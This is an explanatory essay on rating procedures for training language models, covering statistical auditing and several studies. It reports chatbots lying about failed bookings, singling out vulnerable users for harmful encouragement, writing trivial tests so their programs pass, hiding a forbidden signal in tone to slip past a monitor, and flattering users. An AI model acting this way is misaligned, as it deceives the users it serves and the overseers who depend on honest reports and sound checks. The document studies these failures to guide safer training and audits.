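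The study covers one simulated task, one small language model and one kind of judge. It doesn't show that training on human preferences makes ordinary chatbots predict badly, since that training usually compares answers for helpfulness and typically penalizes moving too far from the original model. But a company that uses a chatbot as its simulator shouldn't assume that it predicts as well as it did before that training. Raters may well prefer encouraging stories about the future, and if the simulator learned to tell them, quick approval would again influence the hindsight rating.

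Real follow-ups check the simulator directly. In the example, about ten of every 100 people who invest their savings will lose them, but the simulator would predict three. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a thousand trials. Follow-ups would probably miss something as rare as a house fire, so the company would do better to take that rate from insurance records and check that the simulator reproduces it.

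## How improved ratings can be exploited in their turn

Each remedy changes how a model can earn a rating it doesn't deserve. A shopper with the specification sheet won't believe a false claim about 8K resolution, but a model trained on her ratings may learn to mislead her about something else she can't check. A company therefore needs to know what a model can still exploit after the remedy, as well as how much the remedy improves the ratings at first.

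### A filter that moved the problem

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one task, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

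The researchers then had a second model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who no longer wanted a flight had no failed booking to complain about. This behavior was also harder for the second model to recognise as harmful.

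In another task, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In one version, 98% of them rewarded sensible advice and 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to use background information about each user to identify the 2% and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Public tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. A company that read 100 random conversations would expect two with such users, and about 13% of the time it would find none.

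The researchers also mixed safety examples into the training data. This improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the temptation task, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study doesn't show how many real users would. Filtering did reduce the harm in some tasks, and the models were small ones from 2024. Sharma and colleagues' later analysis of Claude conversations suggests that some real users do reward potentially harmful answers, but they didn't test how training on that approval would affect a model.

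A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will rate it, so it can't single out the gullible ones. A company can preserve this protection by keeping details about raters out of the model's input. The protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages reveal what they are like.

### How much a new weakness can cost

A simple calculation shows how a remedy can remove most of one error and still improve the outputs very little. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and the company keeps the one with the highest score. RLHF works differently, but it also favors whatever scores well. Each score is the answer's true value, meaning the score the rater would give on reflection, plus an exploitable error, such as a bonus for sounding confident. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for true value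 and 1.5 for the error. They are also independent, so answers with large errors are on average no better or worse than the rest.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.80. The highest of 100 normally distributed numbers is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.80 = 4.52. True value and error contribute to this score in proportion to their variances, 1 and 2.25, so on average 1.39 of it is true value and 3.13 is error.

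Now suppose a remedy cuts the error's standard deviation to 0.5 but brings a new, independent error of 1.2.

| Rating procedure | True value of the chosen answer | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rating | 1.39 | 3.13 | None |
| Remedy that brings a new error | 1.53 | 0.38 | 2.20 |
| Remedy that brings no new error | 2.24 | 0.56 | None |
| Perfect rating | 2.51 | None | None |

A company that checked only for the old error would find 88% less of it in the chosen answers. But the true value of those answers would have risen by just 10%, compared with 61% if the remedy had brought no new error. Because variances add, the remedy would do no better than the quick ratings if the new error had a standard deviation of about 1.41, and would do worse if the standard deviation were larger.

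Real errors may do more damage than the normally distributed ones in this model. There, choosing among more answers always helps a little, and the top-rated of 10,000 answers under the quick rating has an average true value of 2.14. But if one answer in 100 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its rating, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer. When it does, one of these will almost certainly get the top rating, however bad it is otherwise.

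Rating errors may also depend on an answer's true value. For example, a false claim about 8K raises the rating most when the honest answer would disappoint the shopper. Training also makes the winning trick more common in later answers, whereas choosing among 100 finished answers doesn't change the next hundred.

### Where the next weakness may be

The table lists the weaknesses a model could exploit after each remedy. "Demonstrated" means that a model learned to exploit the weakness in an experiment, not just that people have it.

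| Remedy | What a model could exploit next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Faults that take longer to find than the time allowed | Demonstrated for short time limits; that longer limits lead to deeper faults is only argued |
| More information, including help from an AI | Genuine evidence that favors one side | Debaters have learned to exploit an AI judge; that models would learn to select evidence for human raters is only argued |
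| Discussion | Arguments that win over a group | Only argued |
| Real outcomes | Influence over what happens, or over what the rater learns about it | Demonstrated in simulated tasks |
| Real outcomes | Influence over what the rater will want later | Only argued, from worked examples |
| Simulated outcomes | Options that the simulator overrates | Only argued, from calculations |
| Simulated outcomes | Wording that influences the simulator | Demonstrated with a language model that completed the task |

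The demonstration for short time limits comes from Wen and colleagues' programs, which fooled students who had ten minutes to check them.

Selective evidence is hard to spot because every piece can be true. Suppose ten trials have tested a supplement and two found a benefit. A model can show the rater only those two and quote both accurately. If she spends an hour checking the quotations, she will only become more confident. A list of all ten trials, compiled by someone else, would help her more than that hour of checking.

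Group discussion can also be exploited. Members of the mock juries could argue for high awards more easily than for low ones, so a model might learn to write answers that are easy to defend in one sentence. One satisfied rater could then win over the others, even against a better objection that took a page to explain.

Rating after real outcomes encourages a model to change the outcomes. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, simulated users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that a chatbot can learn to raise its ratings by changing what people do. Similarly, if debtors rated a chatbot after six months, it might learn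 to recommend loans with low payments that jump in month seven.

### Schemes that take several steps

An AI that carries out long tasks has more chances to influence how people will judge it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two ways a model can score well by doing something its designers don't want. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action, such as a flattering answer, is enough. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that work only together, such as disabling an alarm and then taking the money.

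Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards multi-step schemes because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In the previous section's notation, with each r now standing for a step's reward, it trains the model to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with a supervisor's approval of the current step, a₀:

r₀ + a₀

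The approval is the supervisor's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The supervisor can think as far ahead as they like but must not see what the step led to.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The supervisor rates thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.6. The model is then rewarded for the share of tests the program passes, which is 0.7 if they are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so it favors trivial tests (0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6) over thorough ones (0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5). MONA trains the first step on the supervisor's rating alone, so it favors thorough tests.

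Farquhar and colleagues tried a task like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's main score was the share of those tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its programs scored higher than the MONA model's in training but did worse on thorough tests the researchers had held back.

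In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to lend. The researchers had rigged the "correct" decisions to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted that "correct" decision only 70% of the time. Since a correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

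The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained model scored higher. The higher-scoring model never mentioned nationality, but it described English applicants' finances more doubtfully and had learned to act on that tone in its decisions. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

The monitor probably wasn't the reason the model used tone as a hidden signal. It penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten applications, which could have taught the model to evade it. But when the researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, the model still used tone and didn't mention nationality.

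The third experiment used a game on a four-by-four grid. The designers wanted the player to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But each box earned a point, so a player could score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often this happened, using the original researchers' data. After ordinary training, the player cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in none and played as intended in 99.9%.

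MONA had a big advantage in this game because Farquhar and colleagues had calculated the approval from a perfect strategy. The result shows that training works when the approval reflects good foresight, which supervisors may not have. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With these errors, the player sometimes had to plan more than one step ahead to do well, but even when the errors were large, the researchers could find a planning range that worked without cheating.

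Heath replaced the perfect approval with predictions from a simple trained model. In the best run, the player still never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. A player that has barely learned the game has little chance to cheat, so we can't tell whether cheating would return with more training.

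MONA also relies on supervisors giving bad preparations a slightly lower score. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the AI judge probably gave fuller tests higher scores, although it was instructed to check correctness. The researchers hadn't tried a judge that scored correctness alone. A supervisor who didn't mark down ten copies of the same test would give the model little reason to write better ones.

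### Foresight or hindsight

MONA's advice conflicts with that of the last two sections. Liang and colleagues argue for hindsight because a chatbot can manipulate a rater's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues reply that showing raters the outcome encourages the AI to pursue multi-step schemes. For future AI systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to rely on a supervisor's foresight and to deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as giving the supervisor better help.

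Another version of the loan experiment supports this. A frozen model, rather than an AI judge, read the rewritten application and made the decision, and that decision's score was used as the approval. The model in training could no longer plan with its own later self, but it learned to write in a tone that led the frozen model, which was acting as the simulator, to the rigged decision.

This result depends on a faulty measure of success. The designers wanted the model to ignore nationality, but the score rewarded using it. In the shopping task, by contrast, the outcome was whether the shopper got the feature she wanted. The loan experiment is good evidence that a model will exploit a fault in an outcome score, even if it can only do so through another model, but not that accurate outcomes make ratings worse.

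Foresight has an equally serious problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop flattery and that a model can still gain by giving the supervisor false hopes. The television shopper's chatbot did this in a single conversation, so removing the reward for later steps wouldn't have helped her.

Filan raised a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a supervisor approves the first paragraph because he imagines the finished book selling well. He may not realise that the book he is imagining is propaganda for AI. The AI would then earn approval for starting a long scheme, even though training never rewarded it for a later step.

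Earlier in the interview, Lindner argued for MONA on the grounds that the opening moves of a scheme usually look strange. Under ordinary training, the model can learn a strange move that leads to reward later, even if nobody understands why it worked. Under MONA, the supervisor has to approve of the move when it happens. The argument seems right for tampering with a test or a camera, but it is less reassuring for a persuasive paragraph, which may look good to the supervisor because it is persuasive.

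The two sides also have more in common than their disagreement suggests, because there are several steps between pure foresight and pure hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The supervisor predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The supervisor predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on.
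3. A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
4. The supervisor finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth, because the user acts on the chatbot's advice in a simulation. The third shows that better forecasts aren't always safer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The supervisor would then reward the scheme without knowing it existed. The researchers haven't tested the whole list, so the order is based mainly on argument.

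Which approach is safer depends on what the AI can do before the rating and on who can judge the result.

| Situation | Safer approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives one answer, and the person acts on it alone | Hindsight | The outcome can expose a false promise |
| The AI takes many steps before anyone checks the result | Foresight | Early steps can prepare a later trick |
| The AI can change the tests or records that people use to judge it | Foresight | The result may be false |
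| The supervisor can't recognise a useful step, but someone independent can measure the result | Hindsight | Approval would be little better than a guess |
| The supervisor can't recognise a useful step, and the AI can influence the measurement | Neither | Both ratings would be unreliable |

Liang and colleagues' results come from the first situation. They warn that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes, the cases that worry Farquhar and colleagues most.

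Relying on a supervisor's foresight may also make a model miss good strategies that the supervisor doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move, because a supervisor wouldn't have approved. A model trained with MONA can still do more than copy its supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well the supervisor would do from each point on, the model will do at least as well as the supervisor by the task's own score. When they published the method in January 2025, they advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

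### When the AI changes the rater

Both approaches assume that the rater's standards stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what happens if the AI can change them.

In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. After a while she eats fast food without guilt and is truly happy with her assistant, so a follow-up survey would record a success, even though the Alice who gave the instructions would be horrified.

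The researchers give a similar example with numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his AI shows them to him, he will start to believe them and want more. The first one is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100 to him because he has become a believer. Showing him nothing is worth 0. If Bob rates each step as it happens, two steps add up to 0 and three add up to 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a believer.

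If Bob rates everything at the end, one step is enough, because by then he is a believer and approves of the step that changed him. Carroll and colleagues say that counting only the final judgment gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They think ordinary RLHF already comes close to this, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness. A longer wait gives the rater more facts about what happened, but it may also give the AI more time to change what the rater wants.

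Counting only Bob's first judgment would protect him, but the same rule can do harm in other cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI that maximises what Derek wanted at the start would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI first asks for his judgment, the AI will keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

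Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI can gain by changing the person early and earning approval later |
| The person at the end | The AI can gain from any change that the person ends up approving of |
| The person at the start | The AI can prevent growth or lead people into lives they come to hate |
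| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on changing how their views develop | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
| The person now, ignoring everything later | The AI can gain from clickbait and other quick approval |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it may still change the person |
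| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Reflective judgment belongs in the seventh row because it picks out one version of the rater. This works well for a television, since the shopper wants 8K both before and after she buys. In Derek's case, it leaves open whether the Derek who dreams of poetry or the Derek who has tried it should do the reflecting.

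The examples also help explain why researchers disagree about long-term feedback. Clickbait pleases people at first and disappoints them later, so judging an AI over a longer period discourages clickbait. YouTube explored longer-term rewards partly for this reason. In Bob's case, a longer period encourages the AI to influence him, because it has time to benefit from his new beliefs. Neither a short nor a long period removes every reason to influence people, so a company has to consider which kind of influence is more likely in its product.

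Ratings alone can't show whether the influence was bad. Suppose Bob hates running, and an AI coach persuades him to start. The first run is worth −100 to him, but he soon comes to love running, and each later run is worth 100. The numbers match those in the conspiracy example, yet most people would be glad of the coach's influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that AI designers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

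These examples are invented, and the study didn't measure whether real chatbots change people in these ways. A company could test for this by asking people what matters to them, randomly giving half of them access to its chatbot, and asking everyone again some months later. If the two groups' answers differ by then, the chatbot probably caused the difference.

A company can also ask users at the start what they would count as a good result and which changes in themselves they would welcome. Users would later rate the advice twice, by their original aims and by their current ones, and the company would reward the chatbot only if both ratings were good. This is a modest version of the last rule in the table and shares its drawback, since the chatbot would get no credit for a good change that the user hadn't wanted. Under this rule, the chatbot would have no reason to draw Bob into conspiracy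 theories or push Derek into poetry. The running coach would earn its reward only if Bob had said at the start that he wanted to learn to enjoy exercise. The original aims need to come from a saved record, because someone who has changed his mind may not remember what he used to want.

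## Choosing a rating procedure and testing it after training

A careful rating can easily cost twenty times as much as a quick one, so most companies will have to make do with many quick ratings and a few careful ones. The careful ratings do most good if the company uses some to correct the quick ratings and keeps the rest to test the trained model. One procedure for a fixed budget has six steps:

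1. Sort the tasks by what quick raters lack and by how much harm a wrong rating could do.
2. Collect quick ratings on a wide range of outputs.
3. Pick some outputs at random and have raters judge those carefully as well.
4. Use the careful ratings to correct the quick ones.
5. Train on the corrected ratings, and collect fresh ones as the model changes.
6. Audit the trained model with a procedure that played no part in its training.

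The tests of existing ratings in the second section help with the first step.

| What quick raters lack | If mistakes are cheap | If mistakes are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Show raters the source, such as a specification sheet | Have a specialist check each claim against independent records |
| Thought | Give raters a second look | Allow a long time limit and discuss disputed outputs, plus a few undisputed ones |
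| Results | Ask a sample of users again later | Simulate the outcome, and take the rates of rare disasters from outside records |
| Nothing obvious | Keep the quick ratings | Keep the quick ratings, but still audit the model |

Suppose a quick rating costs 50 cents, a careful one costs $10, and the company has $30,000. It might spend $3,000 on the initial tests, $10,000 on 20,000 quick ratings and $7,000 on 700 careful ones. That leaves $10,000 for an audit with 500 careful ratings before training and 500 after. The audit would usually detect a nine-point change in approval but miss a three-point one. This split is only a starting point, but the company should set the audit money aside early, because a team that runs short will be tempted to skip the audit.

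### Why the sample must be random

Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 outputs are long answers that quick raters overrate by 30 points, and the raters judge the other 4,000 accurately. The average error is 6 points. A company that re-rates only the answers users complained about, most of which are long, might conclude that the average error is nearly 30 points. If it re-rates only the answers that made its raters hesitate, it could miss every long answer they overrated without hesitating.

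The company can give some outputs a higher chance of a careful rating than others. For example, it could re-rate half the long answers and one in twenty of the rest, then count each re-rated long answer twice and each other re-rated answer twenty times. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) use this kind of weighting in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. It gives the right answer on average as long as the company knows each output's chance of being re-rated and none of the chances is zero. If some outputs have no chance of a careful rating, the company can't find out how wrong their quick ratings are.

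### Correcting a comparison between two models

Survey statisticians call this approach two-phase sampling. They measure something cheap on a large sample and something expensive on a smaller one, then use the smaller sample to correct the larger. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a version for data that a machine-learning model has labelled. It gives valid margins of error without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. The basic idea is older, as *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) points out, since survey statisticians described the same estimator in 1976. For ratings, it is

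corrected average = average quick rating + average of (careful rating − quick rating)

The second average covers only the outputs that raters judged both ways.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace model A with a newly trained model B. It collects quick ratings of 5,000 answers from each. It also picks another 250 answers from each at random, and raters judge these both quickly and carefully.

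| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 66% | 72% | +6 |
| Correction | −5 | −14 | −9 |
| Corrected approval | 61% | 58% | −3 |

B's six-point lead has become a three-point deficit, but 250 answers is a small sample. For each answer, careful minus quick is −1, 0 or 1. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, which means that about a quarter of the verdicts changed, the standard error of B's corrected lead is

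√(0.25/250 + 0.25/250 + 0.22/5,000 + 0.20/5,000) ≈ 0.046

The first two terms come from the corrections and the last two from the quick ratings. The 95% margin is about twice 4.6 points, so B could be anywhere from 12 points worse than A to 6 points better. The company hasn't shown that B is worse, but it no longer has a good reason to think B is better.

If the three-point deficit persisted, the company would need about 3,350 re-rated answers per model for it to be statistically significant under this formula. Even with that many, a true difference of three points would reach significance only about half the time.

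In this example, the company would do better to ignore the quick ratings, because correcting them adds more uncertainty than they remove. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes a better option, multiplying the quick ratings by a weight that depends on how closely they follow the careful ones. Here, the best weight is about one half.

| Method | Standard error with 250 careful ratings per model | Careful ratings per model for a three-point difference to be significant |
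|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 4.6 points | 3,350 |
| Careful ratings alone | 4.4 points | 2,050 |
| Quick ratings at about half weight | 3.9 points | 1,750 |

When quick ratings are plentiful, they reduce the number of careful ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two. The correlation in this example is about 0.45, so the reduction is about a fifth.

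Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, with automatic scores as the cheap ratings and human scores as the expensive ones. When they relied on one AI judge alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. But with few human ratings, the usual significance test in some cases found nonexistent differences too often, so they recommend a permutation test for small samples.

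They also found that having both systems work on the same inputs nearly always helps. Using different inputs raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. A company comparing two chatbots should therefore ask them the same questions. The calculation above didn't assume this.

### How many outputs to re-rate

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues worked out what share of outputs to re-rate to get the most accurate average for a given budget. If the company chooses outputs purely at random, the best share is

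p = √[(c / C) × D / (V − D)]

Here, c is the cost of a quick rating and C is the cost of a careful one. V is the variance of the careful ratings, and D is the average squared difference between quick and careful ratings. For yes-or-no ratings, V is 0.24 if careful raters approve 60% of outputs, and D is the share of outputs on which the quick and careful ratings differ. If D is close to V or larger, the company should rate everything carefully.

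The table applies this to a budget of $10,000, with the same prices as before.

| Verdicts that differ | Share to re-rate | Standard error of average approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 1.02 points |
| 10% | 19% | 1.26 points |
| 20% | 50% | 1.56 points |

If the company spent the whole budget on careful ratings, it could buy 1,000 and the standard error would be 1.55 points. So at these prices, quick ratings help a lot if one verdict in twenty differs from the careful one, and not at all if one in five does.

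A company won't know D at the start. In some of their tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues got the expensive rating for the first 200 examples and used those ratings to set the re-rating rate for the rest. They also tried re-rating outputs more often when the cheap rater, an AI model, had higher estimated uncertainty. In two of their datasets this did little better than choosing at random, partly because the uncertainty estimates were poor predictors of the model's errors. Random selection is a sensible default until a company knows where its quick raters make mistakes.

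### Training on corrected ratings

Correcting an average doesn't tell the company which answers to reward. If the company subtracted 14 points from every rating of model B's answers, the answers would stay in the same order, and training would push B in the same direction as before.

The company has to work out which answers quick raters misjudge. It could train a model to predict the careful verdict from the answer and its quick rating, and use those predictions to train the reward model. If careful raters often reject confident claims that quick raters accept, the predicted ratings for such claims will be lower than the quick ones. With only 700 careful ratings, the prediction model can learn broad patterns like this one but will miss rare ones.

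The company then needs careful ratings that the model wasn't trained on to check its predictions, because a model usually looks more accurate on ratings it has learned from than on new ones. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* warns that overlap between training and checking data also affects prediction-powered inference.

The corrections also go out of date as the chatbot changes. Suppose careful raters teach the reward model to mark down false claims about 8K resolution. The chatbot may then start inventing customer reviews, which weren't in any of the answers the raters saw. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that more ratings of old answers can't solve this. If a reward model can't reproduce raters' judgments perfectly, training finds the best fit to the old answers, which may be a poor fit to the new ones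 even with unlimited data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when researchers keep collecting fresh ratings. In each of four rounds, they collected new answers from the latest version of a small chatbot, had a larger model rate them in place of people, trained a new reward model and trained the chatbot again. With each round, the reward model's scores came closer to the simulated rater's. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and the chatbot still exploited the reward model to some extent after four.

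The researchers got the best results when they kept all the earlier ratings alongside the new ones and restarted from the original chatbot in each round. When they continued from the previous round's chatbot, it often couldn't unlearn bad behavior.

The simulated rater in this study was also the standard of quality, so it could not make mistakes. If a company collects only quick human ratings of the new answers, its new reward model will learn the raters' errors, so some answers in each new batch need careful ratings too.

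### The held-out audit

In a held-out audit, a company rates a model's outputs from before and after training, using both the rating procedure it trained with and a stricter one that played no part in the training. Both versions of the model should answer the same new questions, and the raters shouldn't know which version wrote which answer.

The company should compare how the ratings change from before training to after, not just their levels. If the stricter raters always give scores ten points lower, the ten-point gap will be there before training too. The gap suggests exploitation only if it grows.

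The company can test a remedy by training one model on quick ratings and another on ratings collected with the remedy, then auditing both. The figures below are invented.

| Result | Change by training procedure | Change by stricter procedure | False claims about features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings, no remedy | +20 points | +2 points | Common |
| Remedy reduced exploitation | +12 points | +10 points | Rare |
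| Remedy left it unchanged | +20 points | +2 points | Common |
| Remedy moved it | +19 points | +2 points | Rare |

A company that counted only false claims would mistake the last row for a success. It should read the outputs on which the two procedures disagree most, because those probably show the new weakness. It also has to be careful with a model that gains two points under both procedures, because the model may have learned too little to exploit any weakness in the ratings.

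The programming model from the section on time is a real case, since approval of its programs rose much more than their correctness. Wen and colleagues report that raters misjudged 45.7% of its programs after training, up from 31.3% before.

Researchers already run similar audits when an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of three AI models from different companies checked the training judge's scores. An answer counted as meeting a criterion only if all three models agreed that it did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check by a stronger judge every 20 training steps, which tracks, among other things, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A company that checks this often can stop training when that share starts to rise.

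A stricter judge with the same rubric can't find faults in the rubric itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, reports an experiment in which a weak AI judge scored medical answers during training. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge avoided this problem, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, a failure that an audit using only a stronger judge would have missed.

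Models can also learn to fool the auditor. The same review describes a case in which researchers trained models with judges that reason before scoring, and the models learned to write answers that fooled the separate judge the researchers used as their standard.

Two auditors help only if they have different weaknesses. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two AI judges who never saw the training rubric, and took their disagreement on about 12% of items as a sign that they were scoring independently. But two judges can disagree that often and still both overrate confident answers. An audit by people with the relevant documents, or a follow-up with users, would differ more from an AI judge than a second AI judge would.

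An audit also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a company audits ten versions of a model and launches the one with the highest score, it favors versions that the audit overrates, even though it never trained on the result. The company should hold back some questions, and ideally a different group of raters, for one final check.

### When no stricter procedure exists

For a eulogy, there may be no procedure that everyone would accept as stricter. The company can still do several useful things.

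- It can check the parts that have answers, such as names and dates.
- It can add known faults to good outputs, such as a touching anecdote that could be about anyone, and see whether raters notice. If they don't, a model could probably get away with the same fault.
- It can use a procedure that is different without being clearly better, such as asking the family a month later. If approval rises by one procedure and falls by the other, the company won't know which to believe, but it will know that the gain is doubtful.
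- It can have experienced people read the highest-rated outputs with no checklist and report anything that seems odd.
- It can train less. A model that stays close to the original has less chance to find the raters' weak points, though it also improves less.

If these checks find no problems, the company can still claim only that raters like the new eulogies more, not that the eulogies are better. It can then release the new version to a small group and keep the old one ready.

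### What developers say they do

OpenAI has described a case in which it relied on quick approval and overruled the people who had concerns. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

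The update had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before the launch looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call".

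The trial couldn't work as a held-out audit, because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs up and thumbs down, the signal it had just added to training. A chatbot that had learned to get thumbs up would do well in the trial. The expert testers were closer to an independent check, although they had no number to support their unease.

OpenAI promised to let such problems block a launch even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much the thumbs data contributed. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

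OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It had also worked with more than 90 physicians to write rubrics for judging complex conversations, which could serve as a stricter rating procedure. The post gives no results from either effort. OpenAI also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because it flatters them, so return visits need to be checked against another measure.

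Anthropic states an aim very close to reflective judgment in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training its chatbot. The constitution describes acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, while someone who wants to become a better programmer may not. The constitution also asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and says Anthropic doesn't want Claude to hold people's attention the way some media do.

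Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to this, and the constitution has no data on how often it does. Sharma and colleagues took measurements in their study of Claude conversations, but they didn't ask users later whether they endorsed their reliance on Claude. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users this a few months after their conversations and compare their answers with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings they gave at the time.
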